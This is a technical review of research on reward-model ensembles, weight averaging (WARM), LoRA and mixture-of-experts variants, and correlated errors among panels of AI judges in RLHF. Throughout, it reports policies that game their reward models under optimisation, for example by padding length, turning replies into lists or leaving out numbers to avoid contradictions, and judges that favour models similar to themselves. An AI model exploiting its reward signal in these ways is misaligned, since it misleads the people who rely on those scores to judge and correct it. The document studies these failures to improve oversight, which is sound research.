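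The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries agreed with the raters 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Their scores differed more when one of them was used to optimise the summaries. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and those from other runs gave them 2.35. The gain was therefore 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining. The figures for 220-million-parameter models were 94% and 80%, so using larger models did not close the gap.

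Two 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they came from the same pretraining run and in 26% if they didn't. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time. Under PPO, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, a term they take from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified when it reliably produces models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. Human comparisons provide little information about how to score responses unlike the ones raters saw, so a reward model's scores for those responses depend on accidents of training. The resulting errors differ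 between members of an ensemble, and the ensemble can exploit those differences. But the members of a fine-tuning ensemble share the errors that come from pretraining, which the figures above suggest are a large part of the total.

### Giving the scores a common zero

Bradley-Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero point, which each reward model can set differently for every prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to deal with it before combining the scores. It is harmless with one reward model and doesn't change which response has the highest mean score, but it does affect the minimum, the median and any penalty for disagreement.

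Suppose three reward models give response X scores of 1, 1 and 1, and response Y scores of 2, −1 and 1.5. If the ensemble uses the minimum score, X wins by 1 to −1. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores still leaves X 2 points above Y in that model, so it is just as good a reward model as before. But X now has scores of 1, 6 and 1, Y has 2, 4 and 1.5, and Y wins by 1.5 to 1. The second model was the only one that scored Y below X, and after the shift its scores no longer determine either minimum.

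The remedy is an extra term in the training loss, which becomes

−log sigmoid(r⁺ − r⁻) + η (r⁺ + r⁻)²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and η is 0.01. (The paper's own formula has the sign of the second term reversed, evidently a slip.) The first term depends only on the gap between the scores and the second only on their sum, so the extra term pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero without shrinking the gap. A pair with a gap of 2.2 ends up near +1.1 and −1.1. Zero then means roughly the same thing for every member, namely the quality of a typical rated response to that prompt. The reward models for factual accuracy don't need this term because they learned from labels on single examples.

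### Better results, with some over-optimisation left

For Reddit summaries, a win means that the larger T5 model scored the best of 64 summaries above an ordinary one from the same policy. These are the win rates when the ensembles used the mean:

| Size of each reward model | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
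| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, different pretraining more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble, from 2.0 points to 4.7. It isn't clear that this is an efficient use of parameters, because five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model, which has fewer parameters in total. On dialogue, with the best of 32 replies, the gains at the largest size were similar, but the two kinds of ensemble were closer together, at 80.5% and 81.6% against 77.9% for a single model. PaLM 2 also rated both kinds of ensemble significantly above single reward models on both tasks, but it rated pretraining ensembles significantly above the other kind only on the summaries.

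The rule for combining the scores made little difference. With 3-billion-parameter pretraining ensembles, the win rate on summaries ranged from 88.3% with the minimum score to 90.0% with the mean. Conservative rules did better only with the smallest reward models, by about a percentage point.

PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point, and there over-optimisation was plain to see. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. The next table gives the larger T5 model's average score for dialogue policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models, again using the mean:

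| KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretraining ensemble allowed a weaker penalty and a better policy. Quality still fell in the end, but much more gently. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from the mean didn't reliably help. At a penalty of 0.025, it raised the fine-tuning ensemble's result from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64.

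With larger reward models, the T5 model's scores for policies trained against pretraining ensembles didn't fall. In PaLM 2's evaluations, however, win rates declined as PPO moved the policy further from its starting point, even with 3-billion-parameter reward models. The results probably differ because the T5 model learned from the same ratings as the reward models and so fails to penalise some of the same faults. The win rates in the first table are therefore probably somewhat too high, although the ranking of the methods should be more reliable.

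These results are less encouraging than Coste and colleagues' finding that a conservative rule and a small KL penalty eliminated over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of real data, since human ratings can consistently favour some feature in a way that random label flips can't. It probably also matters that Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on the policy's own responses. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons of other models' responses, so their policy's responses were less like the reward models' training data from the start.

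### What every member got wrong

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the PPO policies' outputs and identified five changes that the ensemble had failed to prevent. They used pretraining ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models and averaged the models' scores.

After PPO, about 50% of the policies' dialogue replies were lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the human comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. This is an easy way to score well because such summaries contain fewer claims that could contradict the source. It may also be why ensembles of either kind helped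 little on that task.

Policies trained against the members individually mostly changed in the same ways, so there was little disagreement for the mean to average out. Lists are a partial exception, because only three of the five individual reward models raised the share of outputs formatted as lists to about 50%. Using the minimum reward across the ensemble might therefore have limited the increase, but the paper shows these results only for the mean.

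The lists are puzzling because raters don't seem to have favoured them. A rough calculation suggests that they needn't have done so by much. As *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* sets out, a fully optimised policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the original policy and β the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the original policy writes lists 8% of the time. To reach 50%, the odds of a list must rise by a factor of 11.5, and with β = 0.05, the setting in this experiment, a bonus of 0.05 × ln 11.5 ≈ 0.12 points is enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.12 means that raters choose the list 53% of the time when everything else is equal. Lists would then make up 8.4% of preferred replies and 7.6% of rejected ones, which anyone would describe as about 8% in both cases.

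The policy can therefore develop a bad habit even if raters make no mistakes in the ordinary sense. A very slight average preference among raters, or a chance pattern of the same size in the data, is enough, and every reward model trained on that data can pick it up. Halving β squares the factor, from 11.5 to 132, which would raise the share of lists to 92%.

### Why the members don't disagree far from the data

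An ensemble would still be safe if its members disagreed more and more as the policy's responses became less like the training data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which made ensembles a standard way to estimate uncertainty, showed that they are more uncertain on unfamiliar examples. But Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensemble uncertainty estimates are good near the decision boundary, where it is unclear which response is better, and too low far from the training data. Both can be true because disagreement can grow on unfamiliar examples and still be much too small.

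A bias towards length shows how the models in an ensemble can share an error. Suppose raters slightly favoured longer summaries, and five reward models learned to add 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters. A summary padded with 500 extra characters then gains between 4.5 and 6.0 points, with a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of only 0.5. Taking the minimum still adds 4.5 points for the padding, and taking the mean minus the standard deviation adds 4.7. Under Coste and colleagues' uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5, padding keeps raising the combined score until the summary is 10,000 characters too long.

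All five members reward longer summaries here, though by different amounts. They learned to do so from the same comparisons, none of which included a summary long enough to show that longer stops being better. Different pretraining changes the size of the length bonus more easily than its sign. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that an ensemble's scores can't reveal an error common to all members without outside evidence or extra assumptions.

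### Whether current reward models share weaknesses

T5 is an old model, and five random seeds add only mild variety. A developer today could combine reward models built on different model families, and there is good evidence that these would differ in lasting ways. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then scored one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove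 most of the difference.

Differences of this kind help only if the families don't also share faults. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a policy trained on the verdicts of four models from different families learned reasoning templates that most of the evaluators accepted even though the answers were wrong.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of reward-model failures. Its test set, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of answers, with one good answer and one containing a particular kind of flaw in each pair. For the 784 legal pairs, two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers. An AI model then added a single flaw to each while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other pairs come from an existing general-purpose benchmark. A reward model passes a pair if it scores the good answer higher,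 so guessing would give 50%.

Eight open reward models, with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters, averaged from 67.5% to 84.1%. The averages hide large differences between the 13 types of flaw, of which these are a selection:

| Flaw in the worse answer | Range across the eight models | Models below 50% | Models below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites invented cases | 33.9–98.4% | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves out part of a legal test | 45.7–78.6% | 1 | 7 |
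| Reverses the burden of proof | 87.1–100% | 0 | 0 |
| Removes words such as "likely" | 21.4–77.1% | 2 | 4 |
| Follows an altered instruction | 43.5–95.7% | 2 | 5 |

An ensemble can cover a weakness in spotting invented cases, because six of the eight models scored above 83% on them. Nearly all the models are weak at spotting missing parts of a legal test, where the average is 62%. If seven models at that level made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 75% of the time. We can't tell from the published rates whether the models failed on the same pairs, so the real benefit could be anywhere from nothing to that gain of about 13 points. With only about 70 test pairs for each legal flaw, a rate of 46% is not clearly different from guessing.

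Reward models can also differ when they share a pretrained model. Two of the eight started from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but one passed 75.7% of the pairs with hedging words removed and the other passed 21.4%. For invented cases, they passed 85.5% and 43.6%. The comparisons they were trained on and the training method presumably account for these gaps, so an ensemble built for variety should probably vary both, as well as the pretrained model.

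Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and leaving others direct. All five favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, and hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. On questions they could otherwise get right, the five models also sided between 24% and 63% of the time with users who suggested a wrong answer. Three of the five share a training pipeline, which makes the agreement a little less surprising.

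Reward models no longer all err in the same direction on length. Fein and colleagues found that an older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, scored correct answers too low when they were wordy. Averaging an old model with a new one might therefore cancel some of the length bias, but no average of these five models would cancel the penalty on hedging.

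When all the members of an ensemble share a fault, the correction has to come from outside the ensemble. Liu and colleagues' method, HARVE, supplies one using little data and no further training. A reward model's score is the product of a weight vector w and a vector h that represents the response. For each type of flaw, the researchers collect about nine pairs on which the reward model wrongly scores the flawed answer higher, and average the difference in h between the flawed and the good answer. This gives a direction associated with the error. They then subtract the part of w that lies along such directions. Liu and colleagues applied this to each model's three or four weakest legal categories, and the pass rate there rose by 21.1 percentage points on average. On the remaining types of flaw, the change ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 4.4.

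Before a reward model can be edited, someone has to notice the fault and write examples of it. Those examples are outside evidence, which an ensemble lacks. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy against the edited reward models, so it is also unclear how they would hold up under optimisation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Reward models rely on several correlated features, and correcting for one, such as length, can redirect the policy towards others, such as flattery or a confident tone.

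## Averaging weights instead of scores: WARM and cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of k reward models takes k times the memory of one, and every member has to score every response the policy generates. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) timed the scoring with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. One model scored a batch of 32 responses in 382 milliseconds, while an ensemble of four took 1,543, about four times as long. With larger models, the ensemble may not fit in memory. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models.

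Several groups have tried to get most of the benefit of an ensemble from something close to a single model. The approach that takes the least compute to run averages the models' parameters instead of their scores. It seems to work at least as well as averaging scores, but the models must all start from the same pretrained model, so they share any errors that come from it.

### Merging several reward models into one

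Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, were the first to average the parameters of reward models. The name stands for "weight averaged reward models", and the method has three steps:

1. Start from a language model that has already had some training on the task, add an output layer that gives a single score, and train that layer alone.
2. Fine-tune k copies on the same comparisons, with the examples in different orders and slightly different settings, such as the learning rate.
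3. Average each parameter across the k copies.

The result is one reward model of the original size. Training still takes k runs, but developers often do several runs anyway to find good settings, and training happens only once. To make the copies more varied, Ramé and colleagues also tried starting them from different checkpoints of the earlier training on the task.

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when the networks give identical scores. Suppose one network uses its first internal unit to detect length and its second to detect politeness, and another uses them the other way round. In the averaged network, each unit responds to a mixture of length and politeness, and later layers can't separate them. Fine-tuning both networks from the same pretrained model mostly avoids this problem, because each unit starts out detecting the same thing in both and fine-tuning changes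 it only a little.

The property that makes averaging safe is linear mode connectivity. Two sets of parameters φ₁ and φ₂ have it if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

accuracy of ((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy of φ₁ + λ × accuracy of φ₂

Averaging the weights of two models that are 75% and 77% accurate should give a model that is at least 76% accurate. This doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. Ramé and colleagues therefore varied the training settings only mildly, because averaging fails when the models differ too much and doesn't help when they are too similar.

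They checked the property on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries written by different models from those that produced the training data. It held, and averaging weights gave almost the same accuracy as averaging scores. This is expected when the copies differ only slightly, because the score then changes almost in proportion to the change in weights. Both kinds of average were more accurate than the individual models, but by less than a percentage point.

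### Why weight averaging might forget wrong labels

Ramé and colleagues argue that the remaining difference between the two kinds of averaging matters when labels are noisy. Their argument uses a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer picks out features of a response and the second gives each feature a weight in the score. In each training run, the network learns to use a given feature either in both layers or in neither.

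Suppose one of five training runs learns a feature that helps only to memorise some wrong labels. If we average the five scores, the feature keeps 1/5 of its influence. If we average the weights, the first layer passes on 1/5 of the feature and the second layer multiplies that by another 1/5, leaving 1/25. In general, if a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, it keeps p of its influence under score averaging and p² under weight averaging.

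| Runs that learn the feature | Influence when averaging scores | Influence when averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Runs that see the examples in different orders should memorise different wrong labels, so weight averaging should suppress the memorisation while keeping what every run learned. The model is only a rough guide. Ramé and colleagues suggest that in a network with L layers, a feature learned by a fraction p of the runs would keep p to the power L of its influence. With 24 layers, a feature missing from one run in six would keep about 1%, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that averaging weights and averaging scores usually perform alike.

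WARM tested this idea by swapping 25% of the training labels and comparing two ways of combining a pair of reward models, averaging their weights and averaging their scores. The models were about 77% accurate on held-out pairs, so a model that had memorised nothing should reproduce only about 23% of the swapped labels. In the plotted example, the models reproduced roughly 45% to 49%. As predicted, weight averaging reproduced fewer swapped labels than score averaging, by up to about six percentage points across different pairs of models, but most of the memorisation remained. Weight averaging was also slightly worse on the correctly labelled training examples, which fits the idea that it memorises less in general. It was better on summaries from unfamiliar models, but by no more than about two points.

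### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning with WARM

Small differences in accuracy can matter a lot once a policy is optimised against the reward model. In best-of-n with up to 1,000 summaries per post (5.9 nats), the summaries chosen by a WARM model made from six reward models beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. A larger reward model with different pretraining, used as a check, also scored WARM's choices above those of the best single model. Scores ran from about 3 to 7, and the gain reached roughly 0.35 points with clean labels and 0.6 with 25% of labels swapped. The gain was larger with noisier labels, as expected from the argument about memorisation.

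In reinforcement learning, the policy trained against the six-model WARM beat its starting point in 99.8% of comparisons after 3,500 steps. It also won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model. Quality still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but didn't raise peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were individually less accurate. The best KL penalty was weaker for WARM than for a single reward model, so the policy could safely move further from its starting point.

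These numbers have two limitations. First, Ramé and colleagues ran score ensembles with only two members, to save computation, so the experiments don't show how WARM with six models compares with a score ensemble of six. At two models each, WARM did better, and the policy trained on the score ensemble collapsed early. Second, PaLM-L, a Google AI model, both supplied the training labels and judged the win rates, so the win rates can't reveal PaLM-L's biases.

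### How WARM compares in a test with human ratings

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method, EPPO, with WARM and other methods. EPPO lowers the reward when a measure of activity in the policy's final layer changes too much, because they found that such changes are a sign of over-optimisation. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and reward models trained on human comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the results. Since every other method was compared with EPPO, the results allow an indirect comparison between them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won minus the percentage it lost, so a lower number is better for the method in that row.

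| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, plain PPO | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 | 62 |
| Single model, KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 46 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 | 36 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 | 35 |

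WARM did better than averaging an ensemble's scores on all four tasks. On average it matched the two conservative rules while running only one model. This is decent independent support for Ramé and colleagues' claim that weight averaging is at least as good as score averaging.

However, an ordinary KL penalty with a single reward model did just as well on average and adds almost no computation. Miao and colleagues don't report WARM combined with a KL penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether the benefits add up. Ramé and colleagues used a KL penalty throughout and WARM still helped, so at least some of its benefit probably adds to the penalty's.

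### Several heads or adapters on one backbone

Another way to save memory is to keep separate scores but let the ensemble members share most of their parameters. In a multi-head ensemble, one language model (the backbone) turns the response into a vector, and each member has its own final layer (the head) that turns this vector into a score. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, each extra head adds only about 4,000 parameters.

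Ahmed and colleagues used this design in their replication of Coste and colleagues' work, training a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone with three heads. Averaged over three seeds, the policy's gold score under PPO was similar to the score with three separate reward models. The multi-head model needed one pass through the training data, while each separate model needed three.

That is a large saving, but the heads can't differ much because they share a backbone. If the backbone's vector doesn't encode whether a cited source exists, no head can use that information to score the response. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that using more than three heads may add more noise than useful diversity.

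LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lets the members differ more. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 between them. Each member has its own head and its own B and A throughout the network. This saves memory but little scoring time, because the members' calculations diverge in the early layers and each needs its own pass.

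| Design | Parameters in memory | Passes per response | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k models | k | Yes |
| Multi-head | One model and k heads | 1 | Yes |
| LoRA | One model, k heads and k adapters | k | Yes |
| WARM | One model | 1 | No |

Zhang and colleagues compared three-member ensembles built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In best-of-n with up to 200 responses, the LoRA ensemble did about as well as the ensemble of separate models, and both beat the multi-head ensemble. Among the designs they could run under PPO, the LoRA ensemble did best. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the LoRA policy scored 4.35 and the multi-head policy 4.20, but the uncertainties were about 0.1 each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

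LoRA didn't work well on a backbone that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole backbone on one set of comparisons, then added the adapters and trained them on a second set. All the ensemble members therefore share any mistakes the backbone learned in the first stage.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that the members of a LoRA ensemble tend to be too similar. To make the members' A matrices differ, they stack the matrices during training and maximise the sum of the stack's singular values divided by its Frobenius norm. For two members whose A matrices are single rows of equal length, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

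The five-member ensemble, built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained 1.25% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Its accuracy on human comparisons of helpfulness was 72.0%, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 68.5% for a single fully trained model. The three were practically equal when the backbone was much smaller.

In the ordinary LoRA ensemble, disagreement between members rose quickly over the first 50 nats of optimisation, so it didn't distinguish good responses from the over-optimised ones that appeared between about 50 and 100 nats. In the more diverse ensemble, it rose gradually throughout. A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still clearly over-optimised on Reddit summaries, but subtracting a penalty for disagreement eliminated the over-optimisation across four seeds. WARM can't use such a penalty because merging leaves only one score.

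### UMM-RM: splitting a model and merging it again

Fu and Xue's method, UMM-RM, gets its variety within a single training run. It turns a model into a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a router selects which of them process each piece of text. The eight experts start as identical copies of part of the original layer. One is always active and contributes 75% of the output, while the router picks two, four or six of the other seven to supply the rest. After training on comparisons, a weighted average merges all eight into one ordinary layer, with the always-active expert again weighted at 75%.

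A final step adjusts the other seven weights using 1,000 comparisons. This step probably has little effect, since 200 steps at the stated learning rate of 0.0001 could hardly move the weights away from equal shares.

Training took about two hours, compared with one for a single reward model and four for a four-model ensemble. The merged model ran as fast as a single one. Fu and Xue trained policies by PPO against 1.1-billion-parameter reward models and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the answers. The policy trained on the six-expert version won 36.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on a single reward model and lost 21.3%. It won 22.0% and lost 17.6% against a policy trained on the mean of a four-model ensemble, with the rest tied. The policy trained on the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1% against the same ensemble policy.

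Both versions generally had higher gold scores during training than a three-model WARM. But the gold model had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it can't reliably detect errors in those ratings. The gold score also still declined after its peak, so over-optimisation didn't disappear. Without the merging step, the six-expert model's gold score mostly kept rising, which suggests that merging saves computation but makes the model somewhat less robust.

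The baselines were also weak. In helpfulness comparisons, the single reward model was right only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while the ensemble's mean reached 55.0% and UMM-RM 57.6%. With 500 test pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about two points. UMM-RM seems to improve a poor reward model with little compute, but there is no evidence yet that it would help a good one, and Fu and Xue call for tests on larger models.

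### What a common starting point costs

All these methods lose the extra protection that Eisenstein and colleagues found in separately pretrained reward models. WARM cannot avoid this loss, because linear mode connectivity depends on shared pretraining. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies mainly on length, the merged model probably will too.

WARM's formula suggests that weight averaging could make this somewhat worse. Suppose all five runs learn that longer summaries score higher, but only three learn to check a summary's facts. Under score averaging, the check has 60% of the influence it would have if every run had learned it. Under weight averaging, it has 36%, while the preference for length keeps its full influence. The features that every run learns include easy shortcuts as well as sound principles, and good judgement about difficult cases may be something only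 some runs learn.

Experiments confirm that WARM doesn't remove an error present throughout the ratings. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that when the better responses in the comparisons also tended to contain an unwanted bias, training with WARM as the reward model raised the share of biased responses to 100%.

The reward models being averaged have to share pretraining, but they can be trained on different ratings. Ramé and colleagues propose averaging models trained on data from different groups of raters, which should dilute mistakes that only one group makes. Averaging would also blend the groups' legitimate differences into a single compromise.

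The other option is to build one WARM model in each of several model families and combine their scores as in an ordinary ensemble, where the developer could take the minimum or penalise disagreement. With three families, each response would need to be scored three times, however many fine-tuning runs went into each WARM model. This would restore some of the variety lost by averaging weights, though different families can still share errors.

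## Panels of AI judges: how correlated errors limit the benefit of more judges

The more errors model families share, the less combining them helps. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for AI judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare responses. Nine judges from seven companies were equivalent to about 2.18 judges with independent errors, and on 5.1% of the test items all nine were wrong.

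### Nine judges on a thousand items

Each judge decided whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The sample of 1,000 pairs included equal numbers on which people agreed strongly, moderately and weakly. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

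Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on about 0.04 items in a thousand. In fact, they were all wrong on 51, and gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those. They were all right on 290. So when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently. That panel was right about 94% of the time.

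### The effective number of judges

Kohli marked each judge's answer to each item as wrong (1) or right (0), then calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. The average correlation was 0.391.

Suppose J judges each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error has J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by J², which gives

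σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. Averaging J correlated judges therefore reduces the variance as much as averaging this many independent ones:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers. For nine judges and a correlation ρ of 0.391, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As the number of judges J grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2.56 here.

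| Judges | Independent errors | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| 21 | 21 | 4.20 | 2.38 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.00 | 2.56 |

Five judges provide about 90% of the benefit of nine. Halving the correlation between judges' errors would help much more than adding any number of judges of the same kind.

Some of the measured correlation comes from debatable official answers, because judges who prefer the alternative are all marked wrong together. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the official answer. But this can't be the main explanation, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On RewardBench, they were equivalent to 1.99. That test has fixed right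 answers and asks which of two responses is better, which is closer to what a reward model does.

Changing the prompts didn't help either. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, apparently because their reasoning led to the same mistakes.

*RoPoLL* (2026) reports even lower ceilings for a pool of 13 judges. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 on two datasets of rated responses and 0.71 on a third, which implies ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 judges. These ceilings are probably too low, because scores also correlate when judges correctly recognise the same good responses.

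### How much different model families help

In Kohli's panel, two judges from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, and judges from different companies averaged 0.389. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93. By the formula, those seven judges had an average correlation of about 0.44, so their errors were more correlated than those of the panel as a whole.

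*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger panel at Amazon that checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the colour is silver". The panel had 21 judge configurations, made by giving seven models from different companies three prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Using different models helped somewhat, since their errors had a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.53 for two configurations of the same model.

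For a fixed budget, using different models improved accuracy more than using different prompts. A single configuration was right 88.0% of the time on average. One model with three prompts reached 89.9%, and three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%.

Models from different companies also make the same errors outside judging tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if errors were random. Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the rate was higher for pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for which company made them.

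Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree if their accuracies stayed the same but their errors were independent. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

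Better models may not keep becoming more alike in this sense. Some of the trend could come from mistakes in answer keys, because when the official answer is wrong, good models all give the same correct answer and are marked wrong. Better models also have fewer errors to share. Still, a developer can't assume that upgrading the judges will make them more independent, and Kohli's results with newer models suggest the opposite.

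Similarity between a judge and the policy also matters. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model as correct, but only 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama got 51% right and the smaller Qwen2.5 model got 41%.

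Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without favouritism in the usual sense. In their test, a judge compares a model's answer with its own, so it accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. A policy trained on a similar model's verdicts would therefore be rewarded for many of its existing mistakes. Choosing judges that differ from one another doesn't solve this if they all resemble the policy.

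### When a panel beats its best member

In most of these tests, the best judge alone outperformed the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Task | Judges | Best single judge | Majority vote |
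|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Product descriptions | 21 | 92.1% | 95.2% |

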